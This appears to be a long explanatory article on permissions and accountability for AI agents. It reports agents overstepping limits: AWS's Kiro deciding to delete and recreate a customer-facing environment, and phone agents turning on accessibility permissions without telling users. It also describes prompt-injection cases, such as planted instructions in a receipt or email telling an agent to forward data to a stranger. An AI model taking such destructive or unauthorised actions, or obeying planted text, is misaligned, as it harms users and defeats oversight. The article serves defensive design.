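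Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, including banks, or signs in with a saved password. The check for banking sites uses a fixed list, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising the danger. Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" for the user before a purchase or a message. Anthropic blocked Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites altogether, including banks. That protects Ana's balance, but she can't use the agent for banking.

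These measures did not end the attacks. According to the news site Forkast, around August 2026 the security company Zenity demonstrated one that worked on Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Edge's Copilot. The user only had to visit a compromised page. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious browser extensions could manipulate Claude in Chrome and the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon. Keeping websites apart offers little protection against an extension, because it isn't a website and often has the user's permission to read and change the pages she visits.

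## Agents that act under a person's account

An agent in Ana's browser usually works on sites where she is already logged in, so its requests reach her bank and the shop as if she had made them. The same happens if she lets an agent use her employer's systems through her account. Sharing a login is the quickest way to make an agent useful, because the agent can start at once and reach everything she can. But companies then lose information they use to limit damage and work out who caused it, and several have begun to object.

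### What a shared login hides

Suppose Ana works for an online shop, and her account lets her read orders, edit the website and issue refunds of up to $500. She lets an agent use the account to answer questions about late deliveries. The agent only needs to read orders, but the shop's software sets limits for each account, so the agent can issue refunds too. An administrator can't withdraw the agent's access without locking Ana out. A sandbox on her laptop does little to limit this ambient authority, because it controls which servers the agent can reach but not what the agent does there in her name.

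Suppose an agent uses Ana's account at a shop, and one night the account sends 40 refunds to the same address. Ana may have stolen the money, or the agent may have misunderstood the refund policy or followed an instruction that a customer hid in a complaint. In each case, the shop's records would show Ana's name beside every refund, though each would call for a very different response. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal the unit of accountability, which works only while each account stands for one person. The agent's software may keep a history on Ana's laptop, but the shop would have to obtain it, check that nobody had altered it, and match it with the shop's records.

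A shared login also weakens rules that require two people. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles include *separation of privilege*: a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because a single accident or deception isn't enough to open it. The shop might require a manager to approve any refund above $500. Its software can't verify that two people were involved, so it checks that the request and the approval come from different accounts. If Ana and her manager both lend their accounts to agents, a refund can be requested and approved under their names without either of them knowing.

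### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a disruption that involved Kiro, its own coding agent. The Financial Times reported it the following February, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's article *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

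Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Somebody had misconfigured a *role*, a set of permissions that an engineer takes on for a job, and Amazon argued that this could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual change. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their AWS spending, in one region, and no customers contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and added that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action.

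Amazon and the Financial Times agree on several points about the disruption but disagree about whether to call its cause AI or access control. Amazon did not deny that an AI tool was involved but called the tool's involvement a coincidence. By both accounts, the permissions were broad enough to let one engineer's work disrupt a live service. Both say that AWS afterwards required peer review for access to *production*, the live systems that customers use.

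A person with the same role could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but an engineer might hold an excessive permission for years without noticing it, or might hesitate before deleting something customers depend on. An agent may try whatever will finish its task, so an unused permission becomes more dangerous. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. It also didn't explain in its statements whether the engineer had turned off Kiro's prompts or approved the deletion.

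The Decoder saw a tension between the new safeguards and Amazon's explanation. That seems a little unfair, since requiring a second reviewer is also a normal response to human error. More usefully, The Stack pointed out that AWS had not defined "peer" or explained whether the new rule covered an agent's production access.

The argument resumed in March over outages at Amazon's online store. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case its systems had allowed a user's error to have a broader impact than it should have. If an agent works under an engineer's identity, the number of "AI incidents" a company counts will depend partly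 on how people choose to classify them afterwards.

### Dependabot's smaller set of permissions

Dependabot, one of GitHub's own automated contributors, checks which outside packages a project uses and opens a pull request when one of them needs an update. The pull request appears under Dependabot's name rather than a person's, so anyone reading it can see who proposed it.

Many projects run automatic tests on every pull request, often with access to *secrets* such as the credentials for publishing a release. Since March 2021, GitHub has by default withheld the project's ordinary secrets from tests on Dependabot's pull requests and given those tests a read-only credential for the project. GitHub has no reason to distrust Dependabot itself, but other people write the packages it updates, and malicious code in one of them could run during the tests.

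The restriction can break tests that need a secret. Maintainers can supply separate secrets for these runs or raise the runs' permissions, which at least makes the extra access a deliberate choice. If a maintainer reruns the tests, GitHub records who asked for the rerun but keeps the permissions of the original run, so Dependabot's code doesn't accidentally gain the maintainer's greater permissions.

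Dependabot in effect has its own row in the access matrix. An agent with a similar row at AWS could have proposed deleting the environment, but someone else would have had to delete it. But GitHub could set Dependabot's permissions in advance because Dependabot does one narrow job. Setting them in advance is much harder for an agent asked to repair a live system.

### When an agent is the second person

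Software teams commonly require someone other than the author to approve a change before it is merged into the project. Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben work under this rule.

| Who wrote the change | Who approved it | Names in the record | People who examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Ana and Ben | Two |
| Ana's agent, under her account | Ben | Ana and Ben | One, or two if Ana read it |
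| An agent with its own account, at Ana's request | Ana | The agent and Ana | One |
| Ana's agent, under her account | Ben's agent, under his account | Ana and Ben | Possibly none |

The record is the same in the first and last rows. Giving the agent its own account makes the record accurate, but it can also let Ana approve work that she requested herself. GitHub anticipated this when it launched a coding agent in May 2025, and did not let the developer who gave the agent a task approve the resulting pull request.

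An AI reviewer may still catch more than a tired person. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, its reviewer blocked most of the dangerous commands that the testers had approved. The trouble is that two reviewers add less protection when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a harmful change with probability *q*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they err independently to 1 if they always miss the same changes. The chance that both miss a harmful change is

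*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

If two reviewers each miss one harmful change in ten, the chance that both miss a given harmful change is 1% if their errors are independent, 5.5% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1, in which case the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Human reviewers are not fully independent, since one may approve a colleague's work out of trust. But two agents built on the same model have more in common than two people do, and a prompt injection in a file they both read could mislead both. A second approval also used to mean that a second person had accepted some responsibility for the change. A reviewer can hardly do that if their agent approved it while they were away.

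### A phone that taps for its owner

Inside a company, an administrator can at least decide which accounts agents may use. The Doubao phone caused the same confusion for services whose owners had not agreed to let agents use them. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released the phone in early December 2025 with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into the operating system.

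Sacks (2026) explains in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that ByteDance's phone agent had a system-level permission to read the screen and tap in any app. Android reserves this kind of permission for software that the phone's manufacturer approves, and ByteDance got it through its partnership with ZTE. The agent didn't need an app's cooperation, and apps could not distinguish the agent's taps from the owner's.

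Within days, many of China's biggest apps had blocked the phone, including the shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay, and WeChat, which people in China use for messages, payments, bookings and much else. WeChat said the phone had triggered its high-risk security controls. Fraud also became harder to detect, because banks could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's and so lost much of the evidence about who had made a suspicious payment.

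Users also worried about privacy. In a widely shared video, someone found that a bank balance from the phone was visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. An industry expert cited by Sacks said that the phone sent screen images to ByteDance's servers so that a model could plan each step, but that ByteDance did not store the images there or use them for training.

Defenders of the phone thought the app companies were protecting their business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". The owners of apps like WeChat try to keep people inside the apps, where they control the traffic and the data. If Doubao does the shopping, the user spends less time on Taobao, and ByteDance could send customers to its own shopping service.

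Some evidence supports this explanation. A few weeks earlier, WeChat users had reported that Tencent, the app's owner, seemed to have blocked a Huawei agent from starting calls. Alipay, meanwhile, launched its own portal through which agents can order food and use financial services. But the portal also lets Alipay control what agents do, so it fits the security explanation equally well. The banks' difficulty is also real, whatever motives Tencent and Alibaba, Taobao's owner, may have had.

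ByteDance says it uses the permission only with the user's explicit consent. On one view, that should be enough, because the user owns the phone and its data and has already asked the agent to act. On the other view, the app's owner must agree too. Samsung mostly takes the second approach on its Galaxy S26 phones, using connections granted by the owners of the 200 leading apps in its store, but it is also developing a fallback that reads and taps the screen.

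Agents on these phones can act with little consent from the user. A Chinese research institute that tested six phones with AI agents found that the agents turned on accessibility permissions and operated apps without notifying users. Some phones turned the permissions off after a task, while others left them on after hailing a ride. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University proposes that the agent stop and hand control back to the user for risky actions such as payments. Apps would still have no way to distinguish the agent's taps from the user's during other actions, but banks would have a person handling payments, where mistakes cost the most.

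### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the United States, Amazon went to court over whose permission an agent needs. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, whose agent can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately preventing it from identifying the agent and so interfering with its efforts to manage security risks. A browser normally sends each site a short label describing itself, and Amazon wanted Comet's label to show when the agent was active so that Amazon could block it.

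Perplexity said that users' credentials stayed on their own devices, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). Perplexity also accused Amazon of being more interested in showing people ads. In its letter, Amazon gave some commercial reasons alongside the security ones, such as the agent's failure to let customers add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon was also developing its own shopping agents.

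Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA penalises anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred Comet's agent from shopping on Amazon while the case continued. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if users had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

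The district court relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power ran a site that let people manage several social networks in one place, and its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that from then on Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun, where the bank can refuse him entry despite the friend's permission.

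A two-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit suspended the March injunction about a week after it was issued (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026). On 4 August, a three-judge panel overturned it.

That panel started with how the agent works. When Ana asks Comet to find a kettle, the browser on her computer takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Her browser then sends the requests to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon directly. The judges thought this distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*, where the company's systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

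The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person or a company, but not a piece of software. However advanced the agent was, they considered it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Applied to this example, their conclusion means that Ana accesses Amazon with the agent's help. An operating system likewise treats a request from a program running under her account as hers.

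The judges also relied on the rule that courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading of the CFAA, ordinary users might have faced criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access. Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). The judges thought users who chose the agent would blame it, not Amazon, for a worse shopping experience.

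The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, called the result right both legally and technically. But the ruling is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists several questions that the judges left undecided:

- whether Perplexity had authorisation, since they never got beyond the question of access
- whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing a site itself
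- whether a developer could be liable for its agent under other laws, such as tort law, which covers civil wrongs like negligence

The judges were also only predicting, from the evidence so far, whether Amazon would win at trial. In a footnote, they said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns developers that breaking such terms can still support a claim for breach of contract.

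The footnote matters to Ana because she is the one who agreed to Amazon's terms. If the law treats the agent's visit as her own, Amazon might close her account or even sue her. Law professor Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asked where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. He saw no easy answer, because websites need some power to keep out hostile software, but people can't be expected to research whether they're allowed to visit every site they use.

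The ruling also depends heavily on which computer sends the request. If Ana gave the same task to ChatGPT's agent mode, the requests would reach Amazon from a machine that OpenAI provides. It would be hard to explain to her why that should change the legal answer.

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) proposes asking whom the agent was acting for. Courts would presume that an agent doing what its user asked has the user's permission to be on the site, wherever it runs. A website could defeat the presumption by showing that the developer had used the visit for its own purposes. This would treat similar agents alike. A website can't see the user's instructions, but Wu points out that it can examine the requests it receives and obtain further evidence in a lawsuit.

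The proposal helps less with prompt injection. An agent that follows a stranger's instruction isn't doing a task that Ana or its developer gave it, so a court would still have to decide who accessed the site.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona (2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the August ruling stands.

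Amazon then changed its approach and, on 21 September, filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, saying that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. Because the August ruling depended on what those servers did, a serious error about that could reopen the question of access.

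The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms they had agreed to. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the agent could use stored credentials without seeing them. That would make passwords harder to steal, but the agent's requests would still reach Amazon as if the customer had made them.

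### How banks dealt with shared passwords

Banks had a similar dispute years earlier. From around 1999, companies called *account aggregators* offered to show people all their bank accounts in one place. A customer gave the aggregator her online banking password, and its software logged in as her and copied the figures from the bank's web pages, which is called *screen scraping*. The bank often couldn't tell the aggregator from the customer. If she gave a budgeting service her password so it could read a balance, the password might also have let the service reach other accounts or start a payment.

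Banks objected on security grounds, and newer companies suspected the banks of protecting their business. In Germany, a payment service called Sofort let shoppers pay online by typing their banking PIN and a one-time code into its page. The banks' standard terms forbade this. In 2016, Germany's competition authority found that those terms unlawfully restricted competition, and it did not accept that security required banks to shut out such services altogether.

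The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires banks to let regulated third parties access a customer's online payment accounts with her consent, and banks can't insist on a contract first. In return, the third party must identify itself to the bank whenever it connects, and it may use the data only for the service the customer requested. Since September 2019, third parties have identified themselves with electronic certificates, and they may no longer screen-scrape accounts in the customer's name without disclosing their involvement.

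| | Shared bank password | EU rules since 2019 | Comet's agent on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears to be connecting | The customer | A named company acting for the customer | The customer |
| What the third party can reach | Whatever the password opens | Payment accounts, for the service the customer requested | Much of what the customer's account allows |
| When the service may refuse | When it detects the third party or its terms forbid it | Only with documented evidence of unauthorised access or fraud | When it detects the agent or its terms forbid it |

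The last row helps explain why Perplexity didn't want to identify its agent. Amazon had already said it would refuse access, so identifying the agent would only have made it easier to block. A European budgeting service has a reason to identify itself, because the bank must then give it access unless the bank has evidence of a security problem.

The directive also normally requires the bank to refund a customer when a third party starts a payment she didn't authorise, so she doesn't have to work out which company's software failed. The bank can then recover the money from the third party if that company was at fault. Users of shopping agents have no comparable rule written for them.

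The EU's solution took years to implement and would be hard to copy for every website. Payment accounts allow a fairly small set of actions, and the companies that connect to them are regulated. An online store allows many more kinds of action, and an agent might be a free program that Ana runs on her own laptop, with no company to hold a certificate.

A certificate also shows only which company is connecting, not whether Ana wanted a particular payment. The EU's rules generally require her to confirm an online payment with a code tied to the amount and recipient, with exceptions such as small sums. A budgeting service that only reads her accounts needs her to log in again every few months, but an agent that shops for her would have to ask her to confirm most purchases.

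## Permission models designed for agents

When a European bank asks Ana to confirm a payment, the confirmation code is valid for only one amount and one recipient. Several research groups want to give agents similarly limited permissions, tied to a task instead of an account. The agent would have its own authority, narrower than Ana's, and the system would check the agent's requests against that authority.

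Wei and Xiong proposed one of the most ambitious permission models for agents in November 2026. They argue that earlier access control relied on trusted code to determine in advance which requests a program would make, whereas an agent chooses its requests as it works and may change them after reading something.

### What earlier models took for granted

Wei and Xiong trace this assumption through sixty years of access control. Each generation added something that later ones kept.

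| Approach | What the system checks | What it assumes | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access matrices and capabilities, from 1966 | Whether this subject has this right over this object | Trusted code fixes the requests | A model's output determines them |
| Security labels, from 1973 | Whether data may move between classes, such as secret and public | Labels stay with the data | A summary of a secret document may lose its label |
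| Roles, from 1992 | Whether a person's job includes the permission | Software working under a role does what the role expects | The agent interprets the role differently for each plan |
| Attributes, from 2004 | Facts about the person, the object and the circumstances | The facts are current and the decision is local | One plan links decisions across several services |
| OAuth and zero trust, from 2012 | Whether each request has a valid, limited credential | The user chose software with known behaviour | The software writes its own requests after reading strangers' text |

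*OAuth* is a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to her account on another without sharing her password. The first service receives a *token*, a credential that allows only the actions listed in its *scopes*, such as "read calendar". *Zero trust* means checking every request, even one from inside a company's network.

This history is slightly oversimplified. Office macros and the borrowed programs that worried Saltzer and Schroeder also made requests that users hadn't foreseen, but their code was fixed before they ran.

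### Sending a summary to Alice

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise the quarter's expenses and send the summary to her manager, Alice. One receipt contains a planted instruction to send a copy to Bob.

The simplest control is a tool permission, which determines whether an agent can use a tool such as email at all. If this is the only control, an agent allowed to send email can send any email, including one the user didn't authorise. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited software frameworks for building agents and found that they controlled which tools an agent had but by default didn't check whether each call was authorised.

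The mail service makes a second check, on the agent's token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar example to explain how this check can work correctly and still fail Ana. The system may have recorded the right summary and recipient, but it then issues a token containing only the permission "may send mail". The service confirms that the token is genuine and sends the email to Bob because it never received the restriction.

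A task-scoped grant keeps the restriction. It permits the agent to disclose this summary to Alice, and the enforcement software checks each email against that permission.

| Check | Summary to Alice | Summary to Bob | Ana's passwords to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the agent use the email tool? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does the token allow sending mail? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does the grant allow this content to go to this recipient? | yes | no | no |

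When an agent sends data, a permission system can easily check the recipient because the tool call includes an address. Checking the content is harder because a password can appear in the middle of a harmless-looking paragraph, so the system has to track where the agent's text came from, as SOPGuard and SPIDES try to do in browsers.

### The five planes and the Permit test

Wei and Xiong express permissions in terms of *effects*, such as reading a file, disclosing a document to someone or spending money. A tool permission covers an interface, and one interface can produce many effects. Their model divides the control of effects into five "planes".

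| Plane | Question | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | What may the agent do for this task? | A permission issued before work starts |
| Plan | Does the proposed method fit the grant? | A comparison of the plan's effects with the permitted ones |
| Delegation | Who else will act? | Sub-grants that can only be narrower |
| Flow | Where may the data go? | Labels that follow data through summaries and copies |
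| State | Is the permission still valid? | A shared record of spending, revocations and unfinished operations |

The planes meet in a single test, called Permit:

Permit(*π*, *γ*, *σ*) ⇔ *Ê*(*π*) ⊆ *C*<sub>γ</sub> ∧ (∀*c* ∈ *π*: *κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*<sub>γ</sub>) ∧ *O*<sub>γ</sub> discharged ∧ flows permitted by *λ* ∧ reserve-and-check on *σ*

| Symbol | Meaning | In Ana's task |
|---|---|---|
| *γ* | The grant | Her permission for the expense summary |
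| *C*<sub>γ</sub> | The effects that the grant allows | Reading the receipts and disclosing the summary to Alice |
| *O*<sub>γ</sub> | Obligations to meet before release | Ana approves the final text |
| *π* | The plan, a sequence of tool calls | Read the receipts, write the summary, send it |
| *c* | One call in the plan | Sending the email |
| *κ*(*c*) | The *effect contract*, a list of everything the call could do | Disclosing the summary to Alice |
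| *Ê*(*π*) | The effects in all the plan's contracts combined | Reading the receipts and disclosing the summary to Alice |
| *λ* | Labels on the data | "From this quarter's receipts" |
| *σ* | The current state of the work | Nothing sent yet |

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", ∧ means "and", and ∀ means "for every". The system permits the work if the grant covers the whole plan and each call, the obligations are met, the data is allowed to go where the plan sends it, and the shared record shows enough left to cover any spending. Delegation changes *γ*, since a second agent would face the same test with a narrower grant.

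The first two conditions differ only in when the system checks them. It checks the plan before work starts and whenever the agent revises it, then checks each call again just before it runs, because a tool may have changed in between. At any one moment the two conditions are equivalent, since a combined set fits inside the grant exactly when all its parts do.

Zhou and Zhang suggested effect contracts as a direction for research, and Wei and Xiong made them part of the model. If a mail service starts forwarding copies to another company, its contract has to change, even though the tool's name and inputs stay the same. If the contract is vague, and the service certifies only that its tool "sends mail to anyone", the call doesn't fit Ana's grant, and the system blocks even the email to Alice.

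The same task can require different permissions depending on how the agent plans to do it. Zhou and Zhang compare preparing a report on the user's own machine with sending the records to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, so a system that only removed unused permissions would not block it, even though the first plan produces the report without disclosing the records. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent look for a plan that fits its existing permissions before asking for more.

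### Two agents, one purchase

An agent may hand part of a job to other agents. *Delegation* means passing some of one principal's authority to another. Wei and Xiong require each sub-grant to be no wider than the grant it comes from. It can remove permitted effects and add conditions, but it can't add effects or remove conditions. Ana's agent could let a second agent read the summary and check the arithmetic without letting it send email.

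*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system in which the model that decides what to delegate to sub-agents also proposes how much authority to give them. A model that has just read a malicious file could propose too much. The system therefore limits authority for the whole task before the model reads any text from the project, and sub-agents receive authority only within that limit.

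Narrowing permissions doesn't solve every problem. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, Ana authorises her agent to buy one kettle, and the agent passes the job to two others, allowing each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two kettles, and *n* agents could buy *n*.

The agents need a shared limit. In Wei and Xiong's model, a ledger reserves part of the budget before each purchase and enforces

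reserved + bought ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the limit for the task. With *B* = 1:

| Event | Reserved | Bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent asks to buy | 1 | 0 | The ledger reserves the item |
| The second agent asks to buy | 1 | 0 | The ledger refuses, because the total would be 2 |
| The first agent's purchase goes through | 0 | 1 | Nothing remains to spend |

Checking the limit and reserving the item have to happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could check at the same moment, see one item available and each try to reserve it.

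If the shop doesn't reply, the first agent can't tell whether it bought the kettle. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier, so the shop can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead try another shop or split the order, so the second attempt no longer looks like a repeat of the first. Until someone finds out what happened, Wei and Xiong's ledger counts the item as bought. Ana can revoke the permission to prevent another attempt, but she still won't know whether the first one succeeded.

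An attacker could also split one job into many tasks, each with a fresh budget. Wei and Xiong address this with a second limit on each person's total spending across all tasks. If that limit is $50 and each task spends $5, the system refuses the eleventh task.

### What the theorems need

Wei and Xiong prove five main results. Each depends on conditions that real systems would have to meet.

| Result | Main conditions |
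|---|---|
| Delegation can't increase authority | Credentials include the actual limits, and every effect passes a check |
| Text that the agent reads can't widen its grant | Signed grants and contracts arrive separately from that text, and every effect passes a check |
| Nothing happens outside the grant | Contracts list everything a call can do, and every effect passes a check |
| Total spending stays within the task's budget | The ledger reserves money in one step, refuses requests if it fails, and counts repeated attempts once |
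| A chain of systems preserves all the restrictions | Every system passes on labels and limits with their meaning intact |

The proofs take only a few lines because the results follow almost directly from these conditions. If a contract lists everything a call can do, and the system checks every contract against the grant, nothing outside the grant can happen. Engineers can still use the results to see which guarantee they lose when a particular condition fails.

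The result about text is the most relevant to prompt injection because it holds even if a stranger's instructions completely deceive the model. It limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If Ana's grant lets the agent send the summary to either Alice or Bob, a planted sentence can still make the agent choose Bob.

Completeness of the contracts is probably the hardest condition to meet. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that contracts for outside services are "assembled, not proven", and a single unchecked service leaves a gap. The protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other also lack standard fields for the labels.

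Wei and Xiong specify the model but have not measured it in use. They propose measurements, such as the share of its permitted effects that an agent actually needed, but do not discuss the overhead of running the model. Until someone builds it, the model is best read as a detailed list of requirements for a complete system.

### Twenty-one research systems

Researchers have built or proposed many of the parts. Besides testing commercial agents, Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research systems from 2024 to 2026 that let permissions vary from user to user. They found three recurring aims:

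- **Low user effort** (12 systems). The user describes limits in ordinary language, for example, or software predicts them.
- **Formal specification** (11 systems). The rules have a precise logical form, so software can interpret them in only one way.
- **Deterministic enforcement** (12 systems). The same request under the same rules always gets the same answer, without an AI model judging it.

None of the 21 systems fully achieved all three aims. Of the 12 low-effort systems, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal specifications, but none had both. The aims conflict because ordinary language is easy for people to write but ambiguous, and the obvious tool for interpreting it is another AI model. Michael and Roesner still consider the combination achievable, because other pairs of aims often overlap.

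They thought two systems came closest. One, Prudentia, requires the user to make too many decisions. Sharma and Grossman (2026) designed the other, AC4A, around resources instead of tools. If Ana asks an agent to find room in her calendar for a meeting, the agent might delete another event to make room. AC4A could let the agent read her events for one day without letting it change any.

AC4A checks a request by taking the resources the agent needs, subtracting those it has permission to use, and refusing the request if any remain. For example, it refuses if an agent needs all of October but has permission only for the first half. Each application has to supply the code that works out which resources a call needs. Michael and Roesner don't count AC4A's enforcement as deterministic, because that code could use AI. They also found no concrete formal definition of AC4A's rules. Sharma and Grossman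 demonstrated AC4A in case studies, including a flight booking, so there are no attack rates to compare with other systems.

The survey also found that no system had proved its enforcement code correct, even when its rules were formal. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally handled changes and revocation better, although Claude Cowork had trouble with revoking access to folders.

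### How Progent changes the rules during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools and deals with permissions that change while the agent works. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their inputs, such as "allow Slack messages to Ana". Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

An AI model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a *narrowing* if

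*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means it allows nothing that the old policy didn't. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but an *expansion*, which adds permissions, needs approval. An SMT solver, a conventional program that settles logical questions, decides which kind of change the model has proposed. Even a thoroughly deceived model therefore can't add a permission silently.

Shi and colleagues use an example in which the user, here Ana, asks her agent to do what a colleague's email says.

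| What the agent has just learned | Proposed change | Type | Needs approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Allow a search for the colleague's email | First policy | no |
| The email asks for a summary of her recent messages, posted to her on Slack | Allow reading recent messages, looking up her Slack name and posting | Expansion | yes |
| Her Slack name | Allow posts only to Ana | Narrowing | no |
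| Another message tells the agent to forward her inbox to a stranger | Allow sending email, if the message deceives the model | Expansion | yes |

Emailed instructions from the colleague and from the stranger can each lead to a request for more permissions. The solver classifies both requests as expansions, but it can't determine which one Ana wants. Progent can send the decision to a person, refuse every expansion or approve them all. Refusing them all would have stopped the agent from doing the job Ana gave it.

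Shi and colleagues tested Progent with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two standard sets of simulated tasks and attacks. On the first set, AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On the second, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as before. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

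Such a low figure should help with approval fatigue, but each answer matters more. If Ana approves the stranger's expansion as readily as Claude Code users approve prompts, the solver's guarantee won't protect her. Progent checks tool calls but not the scripts they start, so a coding agent would still need a sandbox.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent with a newer system that tracks an agent's history and budget. With handwritten policies, neither system let an attack succeed in the areas tested. When attacked in a banking simulation, agents completed 59.7% of ordinary tasks under Progent and 58.8% under the newer system, a difference too small to favour either.

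Newer models also make these tests less informative, because a test shows little about a defence when the attack already fails without it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran an AgentDojo attack against two 2026 models in simulated banking, and it never succeeded when no defence was in place. With one of AgentDojo's built-in defences, the attack succeeded against one model in two of 20 tests. Each condition had only 20 tests, however, and a determined attacker would adapt the attack.

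Michael and Roesner classed Progent as formal and deterministic but not low-effort, because they counted it among systems whose users write structured rules. If a model writes the rules, as Shi and colleagues describe, Progent may come closer to meeting all three aims, though the user still has to judge the expansions.

### Standards for agent identity

A service can apply a separate set of permissions to Ana's agent only if it can recognise the agent and knows whom the agent is acting for. Two protocols partly meet these requirements. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. By August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation oversaw both.

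The first version of the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to check who was connecting. Its developers had designed it mainly for tools on the user's own computer. The March 2025 version adopted OAuth for authorisation over the web, and later versions tightened the rules, for example by requiring servers to check that a token was meant for them. These changes are improvements, but an OAuth token that grants permission to send mail is the same credential that failed to protect Ana's summary.

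The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol reached version 1.0 in March 2026. An agent can identify itself with a signed card, but according to Wei and Xiong, the card doesn't limit how much authority another agent passes to it. They point to an extension, cA2A, that adds credentials that can only become narrower. Its developers report that in tests on 5,400 generated delegation chains, each step took about 0.22 milliseconds to verify. On those figures, verification time is unlikely to be the obstacle to adopting it.

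Wei and Xiong report that a 2026 concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence identifies four open problems for software and AI agents: identification, authorisation, delegation and logging. The paper proposes work and doesn't give vendors a standard to follow. The US National Security Agency has separately described authentication and authorisation as gaps in the Model Context Protocol.

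Specialists outside the standards bodies also consider the problem urgent. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 AI and security experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among ways to improve AI security. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell related services.

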